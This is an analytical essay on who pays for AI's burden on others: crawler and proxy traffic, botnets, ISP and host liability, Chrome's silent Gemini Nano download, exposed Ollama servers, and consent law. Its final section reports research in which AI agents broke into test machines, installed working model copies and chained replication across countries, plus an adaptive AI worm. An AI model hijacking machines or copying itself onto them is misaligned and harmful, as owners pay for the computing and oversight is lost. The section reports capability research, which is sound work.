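Charging makes more sense in principle, because it makes a crawler's operator weigh the value of a page against the cost of serving it. Cloudflare's "pay-per-crawl" service, which was in a private trial in October 2025, lets publishers set a price that crawler operators must pay before their bots get the content. But a price only works if evading it costs more. Riley Kilmer of Spur, a company that tracks proxies, told KrebsOnSecurity that scrapers turn to residential proxies when the cost of data is "out of reach". Per-visit charges therefore work best on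 companies that would have respected a block anyway.

Large sites can sell access directly. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity* describes paid plans that include daily copies of Wikimedia's data, a live stream of edits and help from staff. A daily copy saves the foundation from serving the same pages one by one. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the fees cover the cost of crawling. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) consider cost recovery too narrow a way to think about these deals, since the companies are turning volunteers' work into proprietary models worth billions. That seems right as a point about fairness, but a site struggling to stay online may reasonably put covering its server costs first.

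Wikimedia also contributed to the problem. In the discussion published with Mueller and colleagues' article, a member of the Wikipedia newspaper that reprinted it pointed out that Wikimedia had not offered a public bulk download of its media files for over a decade. The approved alternative was to download them at no more than 25 megabits per second. At that speed, a full copy of the 144 million files would take nearly six years if they average 4 megabytes each. Mueller replied that companies want tools that work on every site, and that they also scrape content Wikimedia already offers in bulk. A bulk download of the media files would probably help researchers more than it would reduce commercial crawling.

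Small sites have the fewest options. Some companies have sued, but Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) notes that lawsuits are impractical for open-source projects. Coase's problem of bargaining costs also applies here, because a contract over $900 isn't worth anyone's time to negotiate.

### How hijacked devices burden their own provider

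A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many machines to flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an attacker can direct to do this. Before the traffic reaches the target, it has to leave the networks where the devices are.

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported in early October that Aisuru, a botnet of an estimated 300,000 devices, mostly home routers, cameras and video recorders, had just sent 29.6 terabits per second of traffic to a test server. If all the devices took part, each sent about 100 megabits per second. At that rate, 15,000 infected devices on one provider's network can produce 1.5 terabits per second.

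Providers build shared links assuming that customers won't all use their full speed at once. If 500 homes share a 10-gigabit link, 100 infected devices can fill it and slow the other 400 homes. Equipment can also fail before the links are full. *ASERT Threat Summary* (Dobbins, 2025) describes floods of billions of small packets that overwhelmed line cards, the parts of a router that handle groups of connections. When a card fails, everyone connected through it can lose service. Outgoing attacks above 1.5 terabits per second significantly disrupted several broadband providers. NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) confirms that line-card failures affected subscribers who weren't involved in the attacks.

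NETSCOUT employs Dobbins and sells defences against these attacks, so it has an interest in describing them as serious. Neither document names the providers or quantifies their losses. Comcast told KrebsOnSecurity that it was "not experiencing impacts", but an engineer at another company had seen 500 gigabits per second of attack traffic come from Comcast's network. Both could be true, because a very large network has more spare capacity.

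A hijacked device burdens its internet provider even when it isn't attacking anyone. Aisuru's operators now rent out devices as proxies, and some of the customers collect data for AI. *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet* (Beckman, 2026) quotes a message in which an employee of a small provider said that infected streaming boxes were moving terabytes a day. One terabyte a day is about 93 megabits per second around the clock. Unlike a nine-minute attack, such steady traffic raises a provider's transit bill. A crawler that uses hijacked home devices can therefore impose costs on both the website and the home's provider.

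KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that in March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru and three other botnets, which had together infected more than three million devices. Cloudflare (2026) counted 805 attacks above one terabit per second in the second quarter of 2026 and 251 in the third, and suggests that the police action may explain the fall. This is uncertain because the higher second-quarter count also came after the police action. New variants have since appeared. Dobbins says that devices from one dismantled botnet soon joined others, and that a cleaned device generally gets infected again within minutes of going back online.

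### What the law requires of carriers and hosts

Under the "mere conduit" rule in the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), a carrier is not liable for information it transmits if it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the content. A provider that carries a crawler's requests, or updates between participants in a pooled training run, should meet these conditions easily. Courts and authorities can still order a carrier to end an infringement, but member states cannot impose a general duty to monitor traffic.

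Hosting companies, which store data for customers, have weaker protection from liability. A host is protected as long as it doesn't know about illegal content or activity. Once it knows, it keeps that protection only if it acts quickly to remove or disable the content or activity. A notice gives the host this knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to see that the content or activity is illegal without detailed legal analysis. If someone controls a botnet from a rented server, the hosting company has to act on such a notice or lose its protection. Even then, the company is liable only if the victim has a valid claim under national law.

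The Act covers liability for what customers transmit and store, so it probably does not prevent an uninfected customer from claiming that the provider failed to deliver the service it sold. But that would be a contract claim, and consumer contracts often limit compensation to something like a refund for the hours lost.

The US internet provider Cox Communications continued to serve subscribers after Sony and other music companies sent it more than 163,000 infringement notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new calculation of damages but left Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. Writing for seven justices, Clarence Thomas held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Jones Day's *ISPs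 Off the Hook*, 2026). The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, but not merely by showing that the provider knew about the infringement.

Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's test was too narrow. She would have kept other forms of secondary liability (liability for helping someone else break the law), according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

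Under the majority's rule in Cox, an access provider that merely carries an AI company's crawler is not liable for copyright infringement, even if it knows that the crawler is copying illegally. A proxy company that advertised ways to copy protected works without getting caught would be more likely to be held liable, because a court could find that it encouraged infringement or designed its service for that purpose. Cox did not decide whether a provider can be negligent for letting attack traffic leave its network. That question falls under ordinary tort law, and a victim would first have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty to strangers.

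### Should providers have to act on infected customers?

The first argument for a duty is that few companies would have to carry it out. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten et al., 2010) estimated where infected computers were from the addresses of machines that sent spam. Around half of the infected computers worldwide were on the networks of just 50 providers, mostly established companies. This is partly because large providers have more customers, but the number of infected machines also differed widely between providers of similar size, which suggests that a provider's own policies matter.

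The study is old and measured spam when most infected machines were personal computers. Owners can run antivirus software on a computer, but they often have no way to clean a cheap camera. Aisuru's devices seem to be concentrated too, at least in one attack in October 2025, when US providers were 11 of the 20 largest sources of traffic.

Providers are also well placed to find the devices, because Aisuru's attack traffic carries its real source address, which the provider can match to a subscriber. More than 800 networks have signed up for Cloudflare's free list of attacking addresses. In Calabresi's terms, the provider looks like the least-cost avoider for outgoing attacks, since the victim sees thousands of unfamiliar addresses and the device's owner usually notices nothing wrong.

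The first objection to a duty on providers is its cost. If each infected household needs one $20 support call, 15,000 households would cost the provider $300,000, and much of the benefit would go to people on other networks. The calls may also fail. The small provider quoted by Beckman said customers refused to unplug infected streaming boxes because they had bought them from well-known shops or wanted the free television. Beckman answered that outgoing traffic is the provider's responsibility and recommended a filtering service, but admitted that it costs money. Small providers would probably need shared filtering or some public funding to afford such a duty.

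Detecting attacks raises fewer privacy problems than detecting proxies. A provider can detect a flood from the volume, timing and destination of traffic, without reading its contents. Proxy traffic looks much more like ordinary browsing, so finding it may require closer and more constant inspection. Blocking connections to a botnet's known control servers is less intrusive, but botnet operators move those servers often.

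The risk of wrongly cutting off customers depends heavily on how rare infections are. If a provider has a million subscribers, 1% of them infected, and its detector catches 90% of infections but wrongly flags 1% of clean homes, it will flag 9,000 infected homes and 9,900 clean ones. More than half of the disconnections would then be mistakes. A detector that looks only for large floods of traffic should make far fewer of these mistakes. Even a correct disconnection can leave someone unable to work or make emergency calls because of one infected camera. Dobbins also warns that one common blocking method drops a device's legitimate traffic along with the attack.

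These objections are much stronger against disconnecting customers than against milder steps. A provider can be required to stop outgoing floods and tell the affected customers without having to judge everything else those customers do. EU net neutrality rules already allow providers to block traffic when necessary to protect the security of their networks.

### Should heavy traffic sources pay networks?

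European telecoms companies have long argued that the largest sources of traffic, such as Google and Netflix, should pay towards the networks that deliver it. They say a few companies account for most of the load while access providers pay for upgrades. Content companies reply that subscribers have already paid for the data they request, and that content companies also pay for long-distance links and for caches close to viewers. In 2022 BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, found no evidence to justify such payments.

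Access providers' bargaining power is the main reason to be cautious about letting them charge content companies for traffic. Each provider controls the only route to its subscribers, so a content company that refuses its price cannot reach them through a competitor. South Korean networks charge this way, and the streaming service Twitch shut down there in 2024, saying that network fees were ten times higher than in most other countries.

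The EU has moved away from mandatory fees. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it confirmed that it would not adopt them. The European Commission's proposal for a Digital Networks Act, published in January 2026, instead contains a voluntary procedure for settling disputes between networks and content companies. Opponents of fees worry that this procedure could introduce them indirectly. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

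A fee on senders would also work badly for AI traffic. A chatbot's written answer contains far less data than a film. When a crawler downloads a page, it sends a request of a few hundred bytes and the website sends the rest of the data, which makes the website the "heavy source". Without an exemption for such sites, Wikimedia could end up paying networks to deliver its own pages to AI companies.

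## Device owners who did not agree to host AI

A household device can run an AI model, or carry traffic for AI companies, without its owner having chosen either. This happens in three main ways. A software update may add a model to a program the owner already uses. An owner may set up a model for private use and accidentally leave it open to strangers. An app installed for another purpose may contain a hidden program that rents out the home's internet connection. The burden on each household is usually small, but millions of devices are involved, and many owners don't know this is happening.

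### The Gemini Nano download

Google's Chrome browser installs Gemini Nano, a small language model, on computers powerful enough to run it. The model takes up about 4 GB and powers features such as scam detection and "Help me write", which drafts text. In May 2026, Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist and privacy campaigner, drew wide attention to the download with *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, an article on his site That Privacy Guy.

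Hanff had created a fresh Chrome profile on a Mac on April 23 for an automated audit of 100 websites. A script opened each site, waited five minutes and closed the browser before the next one, and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. On April 29 Hanff noticed 4 GB of model files in the profile. macOS records file changes in a log that Chrome can't edit. According to the log, Chrome created the model's folder on the afternoon of April 24 and moved the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later.

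This is good evidence that Chrome can install the model without any human action, though it comes from one computer. A reporter then checked several others for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, and found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. When the reporter deleted the file, it came back within minutes.

Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model provides security features without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a device runs low on resources. Google also said that in February 2026 it began rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads.

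Hanff had written that home users could stop the downloads only through Chrome's experimental settings or by uninstalling the browser. Engadget pointed out that this overlooked the new switch. But 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026) reports that the switch was missing on a MacBook running Chrome 147, though a Windows machine with the same version had it. Hanff also found that one internal flag controlled both the background download and the appearance of the switch, and concluded that Chrome starts installing before anyone can refuse. The shared flag shows only that the download and the switch arrive together, but to refuse, a user would still have to open the settings in the short time before the download finished.

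Google's account of what starts a download is harder to reconcile with Hanff's test. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), last updated in November 2026, says a download usually starts when a website or extension asks Chrome to start one of its built-in AI functions. But if scam detection is active and the profile is new, merely checking whether the AI is available can start the download. Hanff's profile was a day old and was loading one website after another, so one of them may have made such a check. Hanff instead blames the internal flag. The log can't show which explanation is right because it records changes to files, not the reasons for them.

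The accounts of deletion conflict too. Google tells developers that after Chrome removes the model, it downloads it again only if there is a new request. Yet Engadget's deleted file returned in minutes, and Google warns users on its help page that deleting the files by hand won't prevent future downloads, according to *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026). The developer page may cover only deletions that Chrome makes itself, or a Chrome feature may have made a new request straight away. Either way, the file will probably return if an owner deletes it but leaves the setting on.

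### Two exabytes of data

Google does not publish the number of devices, so Hanff assumes 500 million. If each receives 4 GB, Google sends out 2 billion gigabytes. Hanff estimates that this uses 120 gigawatt-hours of electricity, at 0.06 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, and emits 30,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 0.25 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

Hanff's published range of 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes comes from varying only the number of devices. Hanff also cites ranges for the other two inputs, and including them makes the estimate much less certain.

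| | Low | Hanff's middle case | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 100 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Kilowatt-hours per gigabyte | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Tonnes of CO2 | 1,600 | 30,000 | 280,000 |

The true figure is probably towards the bottom of this table, or below it. The energy figure comes from a 2018 study, and networks now carry much more data per kilowatt-hour. It is also an average, a network's total electricity use divided by the data it carries. Routers draw nearly as much power when quiet as when busy, so one more download adds much less than the average. But heavy traffic eventually leads companies to install more equipment, so the extra energy should not be counted as zero. Updates also add to the total, because Google sends the whole model again each time.

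Some of Hanff's comparisons are wrong. Engadget repeated one of them, that 30,000 tonnes equals the annual emissions of 6,500 cars. Hanff's footnote gives 1.3 tonnes per car, which would make it about 23,000 cars. Hanff also attributes up to 640,000 tonnes to manufacturing the storage that the model occupies, but the owners had already bought those drives, and Chrome frees the space when a drive runs low.

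By Hanff's figures, one download uses 0.24 kilowatt-hours, worth less than 4 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hanff attributes about 30% of that to the household's own equipment, so the owner pays roughly a cent. Storage matters more. Kerns reports that Chrome needs about 20 GB free before it will download the model, which is a lot on a laptop with 128 GB. Chrome also requires an unmetered connection. If it already did so in April, the download should have used up a month's mobile data for few people, which was Hanff's concern, though a laptop may not detect every capped connection.

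### Servers left open to strangers

Many people who chose to run open-weight models on their machines with the program Ollama did not choose to serve them to the public. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and it doesn't require a password.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, spent 293 days scanning for these open servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most hosts came and went, and more than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts produced three-quarters of the observations. Home internet addresses change, so the scans may have counted some home computers several times. The 23,000 are a better guide than the full count to how much computing power a stranger could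 rely on.

The study is less clear about how many of the machines are in homes. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which include consumer internet providers. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks, the same share as the largest cloud companies. The researchers could not classify between 16% and 19% of the hosts.

When a stranger uses one of these servers on a home computer, the owner pays for the electricity. If the requests keep the graphics card busy around the clock and it draws an extra 300 watts, it uses 216 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $32 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone who rents a cloud server at a fixed monthly price pays nothing extra, but their server runs slower. The researchers counted 175,108 open servers but did not measure how many strangers used them, so multiplying that number by $32 would not give the owners'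 total loss.

Stolen data may harm device owners more than the electricity bill does. Nearly half the hosts advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or calling other software. If such a model can also reach the device owner's files, a stranger may be able to get passwords or documents just by asking for them.

### Household connections for rent

Some crawlers disguise their traffic with residential proxies, which relay requests through household devices so that the requests appear to come from ordinary homes. These proxies usually don't run a model on the device. To recruit devices, proxy companies pay app developers to include their software in games, free VPNs (apps that route a user's own traffic through another server) and other products.

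AI companies are an obvious market for access to home internet connections. *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (buchodi, 2026) argues that AI depends on content from the web, while many websites now block visits from data centres. Bright Data, which sells web data, markets a network of more than 400 million home IP addresses. According to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, Olostep advertises web crawling to AI companies for $9 to $399 a month and offers app developers a kit that makes their users' connections available.

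Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, told KrebsOnSecurity about a seller promoting cheap bandwidth to companies that collect web content. The seller's IP addresses matched, one for one, those he had already traced to the Aisuru botnet. This links hijacked devices to the market for web data, but it doesn't show which AI companies bought the data or whether they knew where it came from.

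Brundage and other trackers say AI is driving the growth in demand. They know the market well, but they also sell tools for detecting proxies, and they have not published an estimate of AI's share of the traffic. Criminals also use these networks heavily. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* reports that in one week of January 2026, Google saw more than 550 groups it tracks for hacking and espionage using IPIDEA, then one of the largest networks. AI probably accounts for a large part of the demand, but its exact share is unknown.

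The number of devices is uncertain too, partly because sellers exaggerate. IPIDEA advertised nearly 900,000 proxies in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand. Brundage told iTnews that Synthient saw 50,902 IPIDEA addresses across both countries in one week, about a twentieth of the advertised total.

Televisions are a major source of proxies. The proxy-tracking company Spur scanned 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung sets and found proxy software in 2,058 of them, or 34%. Many were apps such as clocks and fish tanks, which people leave on the screen for hours and which adverts would spoil. Sutter (2026), in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*, points out that a proxy on a television doesn't drain a battery or raise a mobile bill, so the owner has little reason to suspect anything.

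The household supplies the bandwidth, and a website may record its IP address as the source of someone else's fraud. Its other devices are also at risk. Google found that IPIDEA's software sent traffic into the home as well as out of it. Criminals used IPIDEA's network to reach other devices in people's homes and build a botnet called Kimwolf from them.

### What the takedowns achieved

Google took legal action against IPIDEA in January 2026 and shut down dozens of the domains that controlled its devices. Active addresses at two linked brands fell by more than 99%, but the brands' servers kept running, and operators reached them by IP address instead of domain name. Other proxy services also had access to the devices. IPinfo, a company that tracks internet addresses, told iTnews that between 74% and 88% of the addresses at IPIDEA's affiliates also appeared at those services.

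On July 2, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a proxy service owned by Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed Israeli company. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs, 2026) reports that security companies had linked NetNut to at least two million devices whose owners had given little or no consent. Alarum had disputed that NetNut was a botnet. Google, which helped with the seizure, estimated that the operation had taken millions of devices away from NetNut. It also warned that proxy companies recover by buying capacity from competitors, as IPIDEA had done.

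Removing the software from devices would do more to cut the supply. In July, LG told Krebs that it would suspend TV apps that kept the proxy option (Krebs 2026, *LG to Ban Residential Proxies from Smart TV Apps*). In August, Samsung blocked new apps with proxy software and started removing old ones (Keverenge 2026, *Samsung follows LG in killing Smart TV apps*). These bans don't reach unbranded streaming boxes that come with proxy software already installed.

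### What counts as consent

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, to give the user clear and comprehensive information about the purpose and then get their consent. The two exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for storage strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested. The article's wording covers a 4 GB AI model as well as the cookies it is known for regulating.

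In 2019, in a case about the lottery website Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not consent, whether or not the information being stored is personal data. A default setting that the user can later switch off looks much like a pre-ticked box. Hanff, writing as That Privacy Guy, replied to Google that the law requires people to opt in, so a way to opt out does not satisfy it.

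Google's best defence is probably that scam detection is part of the browser the user asked for. But Chrome also runs on computers that lack the space or power for Gemini Nano, which makes it hard to call the model strictly necessary. The exception would fit "Help me write" much better if Chrome waited for someone to click on that feature before downloading the model. Hanff goes further and calls the download a direct breach of Article 5(3), but that is one expert's opinion, and a regulator or a court would have to decide.

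Terms of service are an even weaker basis for claiming consent. Maynard Koch, a network researcher at Germany's Technische Universität Dresden, told iTnews that some free VPNs put "bandwidth sharing" in their terms, which lets proxy companies describe the connections as "ethically sourced". EU data protection law requires a request for consent to be distinguishable from other terms, so a clause deep in a contract is unlikely to count.

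Bright Data says that every household in its network must actively opt in. A separate consent screen is better than a clause in the terms, but it can still fail to get the owner's informed consent. Someone setting up a television may click through the screen and forget it, while the app goes on using the connection for years. A child may accept it on behalf of the parents who pay for the internet. Criminals who control a hijacked device can install proxy software on it and collect a commission without the owner ever seeing the screen.

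To make a real choice, an owner would need to know what the software does, what it uses and how to stop it. A proxy provider would have to say plainly that strangers will visit websites through the home's internet address at any hour, and that this may expose other devices in the house. An offer to "share your unused bandwidth" leaves all of this out. Corrons and Rubín (2026), in *Your IP, Their Traffic*, note that such an offer sounds harmless because the connection is idle most of the time.

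For Gemini Nano, an owner would need to know how large the model is, that each update downloads it again, and which features use it. Chrome makes it hard to guess which features do. Hanff found that the "AI Mode" button in the address bar, the most visible AI feature, sends queries to Google's servers rather than to the model on the device.

Owners would also need to know what leaves the computer. Google used to promise, in the setting for on-device AI, that the models ran "without sending your data to Google servers". That Privacy Guy reported in May that Google had deleted those words. Hanff suspects that the promise was false, that Google is about to change how the model works, or that its lawyers grew nervous. Another possible explanation involves Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Google says that Gemini Nano examines suspicious pages and produces signals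 for this service. If Chrome sends those signals to Google, then Google promised too much in the old wording, even though the model runs on the device.

### David McOwen and the price of idle computers

No general US law requires a company to get consent before storing a file on someone's device, so disputes there are more often about whether someone was authorized to use a computer in a particular way. David McOwen ran the computers at DeKalb Technical College in Georgia and was allowed to install software on them. In the late 1990s, McOwen installed a program from distributed.net, a volunteer project that pooled idle computers to crack an encryption challenge. Georgia charged McOwen in 2001 with computer theft and trespass, which together carried up to 120 years in prison.

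The state put the cost at about $415,000. According to press reports at the time, it calculated this at 59 cents per second of network time, or $2,124 an hour. At that rate, the total comes to about 195 hours.

The program used idle processor time and sent very little data. If it made 100 computers each draw an extra 20 watts around the clock for a year, the electricity would have cost the college about $1,200 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state had claimed roughly $2,100 an hour, but the case ended in January 2002 with a plea agreement for a year's probation, 80 hours of community service and $2,100 in restitution.

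At the state's rate, the download to Hanff's Mac, which took 14 minutes and 28 seconds, would have cost $512, but the electricity cost less than 4 cents. The extra cost to the owner is the better measure of harm. It doesn't show whether the installer had permission, since an owner can reasonably object to software that costs almost nothing. McOwen and Google both relied on a general permission to maintain software when they installed something the owner hadn't asked for. Google has the better excuse, because Gemini Nano at least offers the owner features.

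### Do updates need separate consent?

Software companies can argue that updates serve the user and that agreeing to updates in general is enough. This argument is convincing for security fixes. If Chrome asked before each one, some people would refuse or delay, and attackers could then infect their computers and use them against others. People who are asked often also learn to click without reading.

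In Chrome 137, Google began using Gemini Nano as a security feature to help catch scams in which a fake virus warning frightens people into paying for help or giving a stranger control of their computer. Hanff suggests that Chrome could wait to download the model until someone first uses an AI feature. That would work for "Help me write", but scam detection needs the model to be installed before a scam page opens, because a 4 GB download would take too long.

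Still, "it serves the user" is too broad a test. Hanff's log shows Chrome unpacking the model at the same time as an updated list of revoked security certificates, the website credentials that the browser should no longer trust. Both serve the user, but everyone who browses the web needs the certificate list, which takes up little space, while Chrome works without the model. A better test is whether the browser would become unsafe or stop working without the new component, and whether the component takes up much more of the device than its owner would expect. The certificate list easily passes this test, but Gemini Nano is a separate product that needs 20 GB of free space, so Chrome should ask the owner before installing it.

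Asking people also takes up their time. If 500 million people each spend five seconds on the question, they lose about 690,000 hours in total. But Chrome would need to ask each person only once, and it could do so when they first set up the browser, well before any scam page appears. Google already gives similar advice to website developers who use Chrome's built-in AI. As 9to5Google noticed, Google's documentation describes it as "best practice to alert the user" to how long the download will take.

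## AI that copies itself onto other people's machines

Google chose to install Gemini Nano on people's computers, and app developers chose to put proxy software on people's televisions, but an AI agent can also install itself. In experiments in 2026, agents broke into other machines, copied a model onto them and started it. Outside a laboratory, the owners of those machines would have paid to run the copies.

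### What a copy needs

A replica is a working copy of an AI system on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent copying its parameters, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision. The application code includes the agent's harness, which turns the model's output into actions. The runtime environment is the supporting software that the code depends on. The new machine also needs enough disk space for the parameters and, for all but small models, a graphics chip with enough memory to hold them.

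Most of the data an AI must send to copy itself is its parameters. The parameters of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 GB. Sending them takes 16 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or 13 hours from a home that uploads at 20 megabits per second. If the copy is sent from a cloud machine whose owner pays 9 cents per gigabyte for outgoing data, sending it to the next victim costs that owner about $11.

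Someone who rents machines pays for every extra copy of a model, and so has a reason to stop adding copies. A copy on a hijacked machine uses the owner's chip, electricity and internet connection, and may also crowd out the owner's own work.

### The Palisade experiment

In earlier experiments on self-replication, researchers gave the model access to a second machine from the start. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether a model could also gain that access by itself (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). In each run, an agent started on one machine with an instruction to break into a second and put a working copy of a model there. The run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

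| Model | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
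| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, because they run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own parameters. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another model on a machine it has broken into.

Counting refusals as failures greatly lowers some of the success rates, to 15% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The higher rates, which exclude refusals, are more relevant to deliberate misuse because an attacker can try again when a model refuses.

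Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre chip, matches GPT-5.4. But with so few runs, each model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%, so the two could differ quite a lot. Claude improved from 2 successes in 36 to 29 in 36 between models released nine months apart, a change much too large to be chance.

Most of the models were better at breaking in than at copying. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but produced only six working copies. In the other 31 runs, a real owner would still have had an intruder to remove, even though no replica was running.

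The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The model copied itself to the American machine, that copy made another on the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy started one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. In a real case, a chain like this might fall under the laws of several countries.

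This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, each step started from a working copy, and the agent succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. Combined with the 19% rate for the first step, this gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three steps with one try at each. But a real replica could keep trying. At 6% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 71% chance of at least one success.

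All these rates come from easy targets. The researchers planted one simple weakness in each machine, left out the defences a company would normally have, such as intrusion detection, and told the agent which machine to attack. On the open internet, the agent would first have to find a vulnerable machine with a suitable chip. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, since few servers have such a chip. The agents also copied a model because they were instructed to, so the experiment measures ability and provides little evidence about whether an AI would do this on its own initiative.

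### A worm that runs on its hosts' chips

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by fixing the weaknesses those attacks use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine. They tested it in 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62%, and took about five days to reach half the network.

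The worm put a copy of the model on machines with a suitable graphics chip. Weaker machines, such as internet-connected devices, ran only the agent software and sent their queries to a machine that had the model. The costs to owners would therefore be very uneven. Someone with a powerful workstation might pay for most of the computing used to attack the whole office, while the owner of a hijacked camera would hardly notice the extra electricity use.

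These results also come from favourable conditions. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The model kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself, so the researchers gave it special installation tools. With them, it started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The experiment is good evidence that the worm can adapt to different machines, but it doesn't show how far the worm would get in a well-defended company.

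Guan and colleagues argue that because the worm runs on stolen computing power, "the attacker's marginal cost per new infection is zero", meaning that hijacking one more machine costs the attacker nothing. This seems right if we exclude the cost of building the worm and the risk of arrest. They acknowledge that ordinary worms also spread almost for free. But tailoring an attack to a particular target used to be expensive, because it took skilled people a lot of time. This worm does that work with computing power that the owners of the hijacked machines pay for.

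An attacker who runs AI on someone else's machine doesn't pay for the computing, so can profit from activity that would otherwise lose money. Suppose a copy uses $36 of computing a day and earns the attacker $1. An operator who paid for the machine would switch the copy off, but the attacker keeps it running for the $1, and the host loses $36.

### What the hosts would pay

Air and colleagues put the rental price of a machine with one A100, the chip that ran the smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, 1,000 such machines running for 30 days cost:

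1,000 machines × 720 hours × $1.50 = $1,080,000

That is $1,080 per host, before clean-up and lost use. If a technician charges $80 an hour and needs five hours per machine, clean-up adds $400 per host, or $400,000 in total. A company that has to rent a second machine for its own work in the meantime pays the $1.50 twice.

The hosts are billed the full $1.08 million only if they rent the machines by the hour and would otherwise have switched them off. A host that owns its server pays mostly for electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, an extra 400 watts around the clock costs $43 over the 30 days, or $43,000 for all 1,000 machines. The rest of the $1.08 million is the value of the computing time, which the host loses only if it would have used that time or rented it out.

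The calculation also assumes all 1,000 copies run for the whole month. If a worm started on one machine and doubled every three days, it would reach about 1,000 copies in 30 days, by which time the machines' owners would have lost about $160,000 in computing time. After that they would lose $36,000 a day. Because most of the cost comes late, detecting the worm early would save a lot of money.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. A host that stopped a copy after ten days would have lost $360 in computing time. Few people would hire a lawyer over $360, even if they knew whom to sue.

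With cheap devices, each owner's share of the cost would be even smaller. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic with small models on household hardware. In one, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. If each box were in a different home and drew an extra 10 watts, each household would pay about $1 more a month for electricity.

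### When the developer pays: ROME

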